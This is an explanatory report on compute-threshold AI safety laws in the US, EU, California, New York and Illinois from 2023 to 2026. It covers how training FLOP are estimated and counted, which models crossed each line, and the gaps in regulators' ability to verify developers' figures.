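# What Compute-Triggered AI Safety Laws Produced, 2023 to 2026

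## What a compute-triggered duty is and how to judge one

A compute-triggered duty is a legal obligation that applies to the developer of an AI model once the computation used to train the model passes a fixed amount. The developer may have to tell a government agency about the model, assess and publish its risks, or report serious incidents. Between October 2023 and July 2026, the US federal government, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois each adopted such duties. The federal ones lasted less than fifteen months. All of them are meant for the few companies that build the largest general-purpose models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

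### Training compute and its units

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers until the output improves, and every pass takes arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training. It is an amount, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

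One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that pace, it would need about ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP, a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand to reach 10^26. Developers finish in months because they run thousands of chips at once.

Those three powers of ten recur in the laws. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large training runs, found that two Go-playing programs from 2017 were the first models above 10^23 FLOP. Its list of models over 10^25 FLOP provides a point of comparison for each of the higher figures.

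| Training compute | Where the laws use it | A known model above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The EU's rough test for a general-purpose AI model; a special US line for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023), about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | The 2023 US executive order; California; New York | Grok-3 (xAI, 2025), about 4.6 × 10^26 |

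The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run where it can, and otherwise infers it from the model's test scores. When it tested the second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. What a developer must include in its own count is a separate and disputed legal question.

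### Why lawmakers chose compute

Laws use compute as a trigger largely because developers can estimate it before training. A law that requires precautions before release needs a measure available by then, which rules out counting users, and nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. Large training runs are expensive enough that companies plan them closely, and a developer can calculate the total compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. The European Commission therefore expects companies to make the estimate before a large training run starts.

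Cost also keeps the group small. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching both thresholds. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and working at 40% of their rated speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP then takes 34.7 million chip-hours, or about $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raises the total to $104 million, or $10.4 million for 10^25. The European Commission has put the cost of a 10^25 model higher, at tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, a university laboratory or a small start-up is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, though. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

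The third attraction was that compute roughly tracked what models could do. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and parameters grow together. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* relies on this when it describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The link between prediction error and practical ability is looser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Such jumps are a reason to watch the biggest training runs, but also to doubt that a FLOP count reveals what a given model can do.

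A persistent objection to compute triggers is that compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what happens if 10^26 is the size of model needed to cure cancer. Small models can also be dangerous. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it searched for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

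Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is loose. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as a less direct proxy for risk than capability, which is itself imperfect. Both works conclude that exceeding a compute threshold should prompt an inquiry into a model but should not determine which safeguards it needs.

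That answer deals with half of the objection, the case where a harmless model crosses the line and its developer has the modest burden of filing some reports. If a dangerous model stays under the line, the regulator may hear nothing, and a law that only starts inquiries offers no remedy. This second error becomes more likely over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace had held from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2023 with roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's lower threshold. Developers can also improve performance by using more computation each time someone runs the model, which doesn't count as training.

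### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The two figures differ by a factor of ten because their drafters wanted to cover different models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations on 30 October 2023, when no known model had reached it. That was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, so the order was meant to inform the government about the next generation of models while companies were still planning them. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold at 10^23 because they need far less computation. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, so the numbers were provisional.

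The EU's figure surfaced five weeks later. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that a compromise text in the closing AI Act negotiations automatically classed models above 10^25 FLOP as "systemic". Some of the most advanced existing models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, were above this threshold. The Commission said it was meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Clark predicted in March 2024 that it would cover more companies than the drafters expected, and guessed that the French firm Mistral was already over it.

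A threshold meant to capture "the most advanced" models has to change as those models do. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as requiring this, and the European Commission can change the number without new legislation. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the 10^25 threshold as under review. President Trump revoked the US order, which had set a threshold of 10^26, in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) with an estimate above 10^26, came out the following month. The order had also covered planned training, so it could have applied before any model above the threshold was finished.

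### Three legal forms

Executive Order 14110 used the simplest design, in which crossing a compute threshold creates the duty. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its plans, how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. The company had to report even if it could show that the model was harmless.

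In the EU, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore counts as a systemic-risk model, unless its provider persuades the Commission that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. Good safeguards are generally not enough, because on the Commission's reading safeguards reduce a model's risk without changing the fact that it presents one. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's case. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case, and it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

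California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large one, with heavier duties. New York has adopted the same scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Earlier proposals in both states used spending instead of revenue. California's failed bill SB 1047 covered models costing at least $100 million, and Mondaq describes an original New York test of $100 million in total compute costs. Unlike spending on compute, revenue reflects the company's capacity to handle paperwork rather than the model itself, so a well-funded newcomer with an enormous model and few customers would carry the lighter duties.

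### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023, United States: President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with a line at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- 12 July 2024, European Union: the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and enforcement on 2 August 2026.
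- September 2024, California: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have combined 10^26 operations with the $100 million cost test.
- September 2025, California: Newsom signed SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026.
- 19 December 2025, New York: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026 and the start of the duties to 1 January 2027.
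- 6 July 2026, Illinois: Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that it joins a large-compute test to revenue above $500 million, and ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) that it requires yearly independent audits.

States passed their laws despite federal resistance. On 11 December 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

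### Four questions for judging a duty

A law can be in force and have little effect, so four questions help in judging a compute-triggered duty. Did the duty apply to the right developers? Did those developers tell the regulator what the law required? Did the regulator check? Did the developers change their conduct? Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

Even if the threshold is set in the right place and covers every developer it should, the regulator may not learn that a model has crossed it, because the developer calculates the compute and holds the records. Under the EU Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will. If no notice arrives, an outsider can rarely tell whether the provider broke the rule or stayed under the threshold. Epoch AI's list contained 33 models with estimates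 of at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that its researchers believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out. As one possible remedy, Heim and Koessler suggest that the cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

A notification or safety document gives officials only the developer's account. To check it, they need legal powers, skilled staff and access to the model. In the EU, the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three months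 later, campaign groups and researchers arguing for stronger enforcement wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rested on providers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

An inspector may find, after a thorough inspection, that a company fully follows its safety document, even though the company would have done the same without the law. This is plausible because the Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies months before it issued the order. Showing that a law changed a developer's conduct requires comparing that conduct with what the same developer did earlier, or with what a developer not covered by the law did at the same time.

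A duty could also change companies' behaviour without anyone checking whether they comply. Heim and Koessler expected this of the American order, which required companies to share the results of red-teaming but didn't require them to do any. They argued that companies would run the tests anyway, because having nothing to share would look irresponsible to the government.

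## How a developer works out whether a model crosses the line

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the model's size by the amount of data it processed, or by using hardware records to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder, and the EU, California and the federal government answered that question differently.

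The most detailed instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They let a provider choose either method. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Counting from the model's design

For a standard large language model, the formula is:

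C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more operations.

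D includes repeated tokens. One model in the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can pass a threshold that a larger one misses. Another of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold in the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model.

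Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an easy case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is almost four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. The rest do no arithmetic for that token, so P should be the 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

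6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, in which every token uses all of them. For other designs, it tells providers to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each. Researchers also use the active parameter count for mixture-of-experts models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does so in its compute estimates.

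### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieved.

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for LLaMA 65B, an earlier model that Meta trained on 2,048 chips. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

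Suppose a developer runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and the Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second:

100,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The cluster performs about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so this run passes the EU threshold on the third day and the American one on the thirtieth. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

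DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, which can be used to check the earlier estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, whose peak speed for this kind of work matches the H100's. Dividing the estimate by that time gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 35% utilisation, which is plausible.

Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation would have estimated 4.7 × 10^24. The error could be larger still, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process about twice as fast. At that higher peak speed, 50% utilisation gives 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The accuracy of the hardware method therefore depends on how well the developer measures utilisation. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, so using lower-precision numbers does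 not reduce the total.

### What each law counts

The examples so far cover pre-training, the long initial run that gives a model its general abilities. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards answers that score well. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning an AI model generated it. A developer can merge the parameters of several models, or distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it.

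| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Order silent; the Commerce Department's proposed rule treated both as training |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Silent | Silent |
| Training behind merged or reused parameters | Counts | Silent on merging; counts later changes to an earlier model | Silent |
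| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Silent | Silent |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if people only learned lessons from them | Silent | Silent |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Do not count | Silent | Silent |

Under the EU's general rule, a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. It does not count an experiment whose results it discards, even if its staff learned something useful from it. This exclusion also seems to cover an abandoned pre-training run. The guidelines are less clear about whether to count the discarded steps when a run goes wrong partway and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy.

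Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model has to write many answers before the software can score them. The guidelines do not specifically mention the compute used to write those answers, but the general rule and the treatment of synthetic data both suggest that it counts. The guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train a separate reward model, which does the scoring. Counting the answers would have made little difference for DeepSeek-V3, because all the training after pre-training and an extension of the model's input length took only 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. For a developer that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, it could determine whether the model crosses the line.

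The exclusion for distillation may matter more. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in its R1 series, and under the EU rule the computation used to train the R1 model would not count towards V3's total. A smaller model can therefore gain some of a larger one's abilities while staying under the threshold, although the larger model's training still counts towards its own total. Computation used to generate private training text with the larger model would still count towards the smaller model's total, as synthetic data.

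*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has a shorter definition, which counts the computing power that went into the first training run and into any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Under the law, the total "shall include" these items, which leaves open whether generating synthetic data also counts. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's 10^26-operation model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, that much computing power.

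Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), had no rule for counting operations and left the technical details to the Commerce Department. Commerce's September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024) defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without that counting rule, two developers could report totals for the same run that differed by a factor of two.

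Commerce applied the threshold to a "training run", while the EU and California use a cumulative total. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Under California's law, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the state's threshold. Under the federal proposal, the developer could have argued that these were two runs, neither of which exceeded 10^26.

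### Modifying another company's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model's behaviour significantly.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens would use 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute. It would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens to become the provider of the modified model. That model would count as a systemic-risk model because the original did, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be this large at present.

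If a company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as its cutoff: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. If Meta had kept Llama's figures secret, a company modifying Llama could have taken on a provider's duties with about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have needed.

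The rule also leaves a gap just above the EU threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, because the guidelines include the compute used to produce reused parameters. But B does not become the provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute, and A did not make the modification, so under the guidelines' criterion neither company would have to notify the Commission. If A had done the extra training itself, it would have to notify the Commission, because a provider's later work on a model counts towards the same total. However, the one-third criterion is only indicative, and the Commission can still designate a model it considers capable enough.

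### A model close to the threshold

Small decisions about what to count matter most when a total is near 10^25 FLOP. A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 14 trillion tokens, uses 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and another 1.0 × 10^24 in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer also uses another model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text, and keeps a tenth of it. Generating text takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so generating all 5 trillion tokens adds another 1.0 × 10^24.

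| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| All of these, plus only the synthetic text it kept | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| All of these, plus all the synthetic text it generated | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus repeated work to save memory during pre-training | 1.32 × 10^25 | Yes |

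The fourth row follows the EU guidelines. The developer could bring the count back to 9.4 × 10^24 without changing the model by making the synthetic text public. The Commission excludes public synthetic text because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

The last row reflects a common technique called recomputation. To save memory, developers discard some intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. This raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a training-time formula that uses the factor of eight. The EU does not require providers to count the repeated work, so a developer that calculates its total from how busy its chips were may overstate its legal figure by up to a third.

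The EU also accepts estimates that, in the provider's best judgement, are accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer estimates 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.22 × 10^25 without breaking this rule. Under the guidelines, providers compare the estimate itself with the threshold, so the margin doesn't require this developer to notify as a precaution. Neither SB 53 nor the executive order specifies a margin.

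A higher threshold would put this model well outside the systemic-risk presumption. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but in April 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### When the estimate is due

In the EU, the estimate is due before the main pre-training run starts. If it is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider reports the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking actual and expected compute, even after release, because later fine-tuning can push the model over the threshold.

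Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. The federal proposal would have gone further by requiring companies to report runs they planned to begin within six months.

### Who can verify the figure

Regulators mostly rely on the developer's own compute figure. The provider's notification to the Commission includes the total compute and a description of the method, and the provider should document its assumptions, but the guidelines do not ask it to submit chip logs. The Commission can request more information, and it can fine a provider that should have notified and did not. To use those powers well, it first needs some reason to doubt a reported figure or to suspect that a provider should have reported one.

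California officials may not see a model's training compute figure, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish one. Developers must publish other details about a new frontier model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company that decides its model is below 10^26 operations does not have to explain its calculation to anyone.

The American order gave officials more ways to check. Commerce based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 101,000 H100 chips at the Commission's rating. A cluster of that size needs about 29 days at 40% utilisation to perform 10^26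 operations, so officials could have worked out whether a reported total was possible. Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires cluster reports.

Anyone can repeat the calculations for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers published the inputs. When a developer does not publish them, outsiders may have to infer compute from test scores, as Epoch AI does. That method is far too imprecise to tell whether a model is slightly above or below a threshold.

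A regulator could ask for both a design-based and a hardware-based estimate and investigate if they disagreed. This would catch some mistakes, such as a wrong parameter count, but not a training stage that the developer left out of both estimates. Only the developer, or the cloud company that rented it the chips, would have the records to show that omission.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, taking into account how early a developer can tell that the law covers it and whether anyone else can verify the answer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

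## Which developers and models the thresholds caught and missed

Few developers publish their training compute, so the best public count of models above the thresholds relies on outside estimates. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models from 12 developers that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that only two of them used more than 10^26. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable in the world.

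### How many models crossed each line

| Year announced | Models at or above 10^25 | Of these, above 10^26 | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | Google, Inflection, OpenAI |
| 2024 | 18 | 0 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
| 2025, to mid-year | 11 | 2 | Anthropic, Google, Huawei, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Three Chinese companies made four: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two of Zhipu's GLM-4 models. Mistral, the only European developer, made two. In March 2024, Clark guessed that Mistral was already over the EU threshold. That was probably right, but only just, because the estimate for Mistral's first model on the list is 1.1 × 10^25.

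Most of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It estimated Mistral Large's compute from the reported training cost and a cloud company's prices. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and below the threshold. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, assuming the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. This assumption becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

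The count above 10^26 is even less certain. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model with an estimate over that threshold and is the only clear case. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It inferred 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from test scores. If that estimate were too low by the method's average error, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

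A developer does not necessarily have legal duties for a model on the list. Epoch AI counts each base model once, not its fine-tuned versions, and cannot count unannounced models. The EU's duties apply only to models on the EU market, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on that market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. That grace period covers nearly every model on the list.

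In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The middle scenario assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Even at that growth rate, the projected count could be too high if leading developers need far less compute for most of their models than for their largest.

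### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss frontier models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models and that many used far less than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

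backslashN (2026), citing McCandlish, noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. It is therefore close to what counts under SB 53. It is unclear whether Anthropic also included the compute it used to generate synthetic data.

"Most" allows for some models above the threshold. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who publishes compute estimates, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had used less. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. If the new guess is right, someone who follows the subject closely had overestimated by a factor of at least three, which shows how little outsiders can do to check a developer's claim to be under the threshold.

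Under SB 53, a single model above 10^26 operations makes its developer a frontier developer, according to National Law Review. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the duties of frontier developers, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Most of these duties concern the developer's frontier models, so they don't cover its models below the threshold.

| SB 53 duty | Who has it | If a model used less than 10^26 |
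|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Any frontier developer, for each new frontier model it deploys | No report is due on that model |
| Incident report | Any frontier developer, for incidents involving its frontier models | The developer need not report an incident involving only that model |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The developer still needs a framework if another of its models is over the line, but the framework need not cover this one |

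If Nesov's guesses are correct, Mythos and Fable make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 would not have required it to publish a transparency report when it released Opus 4.8. If Anthropic published the same information anyway, that would be poor evidence that the law had changed its conduct.

A rival that trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and had never started a larger training run, would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

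The EU threshold probably still covers most of these models, because it is ten times lower. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's frontier models would have had to cost much less than that to train to fall outside the EU's stricter tier.

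On LessWrong, backslashN argued more broadly that the disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and the methods developed in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. Those numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why a threshold has to fall as methods improve if it is to keep catching the same abilities. Yet it may have to rise to catch only the leading models.

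### DeepSeek, small models and longer reasoning

The same problem had appeared two years earlier with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's technical report said the model performed comparably to the leading closed models of late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that two of those, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were trained with 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times the 3.3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used. The EU's presumption of systemic risk therefore covered the two American models but not a Chinese model with similar abilities.

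The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, pointed out that DeepSeek's models also fall below California's compute threshold, even though US government tests found them easier to hijack and to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). Weak safeguards make a model easier to misuse, though not more capable, and a compute threshold measures neither capability nor ease of misuse.

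The EU's systemic-risk tier matters especially for a company like DeepSeek that lets anyone download its models. The Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from most of its documentation duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model. An efficient open model below 10^25 FLOP therefore avoids the stricter duties and some of the ordinary ones.

Other Chinese models also performed better than their training compute would suggest. When Epoch AI checked its method of estimating compute from test scores, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, though the model had used only 7.9 × 10^24. It put DeepSeek-V2 at more than four times the 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP that model had used. The method underestimated Llama 3.1 405B, giving 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the actual 3.8 × 10^25.

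Small versions of large models can also fall below the thresholds. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP but thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are below it because of their size. Distillation can make such models more capable without adding much to the compute that counts toward a threshold. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 gained some of its ability through distillation from Mythos 5. Missing a small model matters less when a regulator already supervises the large one, because the regulator knows where the small model's abilities came from. The regulator lacks that information if the developer keeps the large model to itself.

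A user can also get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer, which does not change its training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000. Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores, because the extra computation during answering would have distorted the result.

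California's lawmakers knew about these weaknesses. An expert report for Governor Newsom in June 2025 argued that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The experts preferred to assess what a model can do, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves under attack. Under that approach, a small model that helped design malware would get scrutiny, while a large one used only for business analytics might not. SB 53 kept the fixed threshold, but lawmakers included a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need another law.

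### Models that developers keep to themselves

Kaplan's article included charts with three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A developer's most capable model may therefore be available only to its own staff, and the laws differ on whether such a model counts.

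The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. These exclusions make little difference to notification if the developer plans to release the model in the EU, because the two-week deadline can start while the company is still planning the training run. They are harder to apply to a model that the developer never intends to sell.

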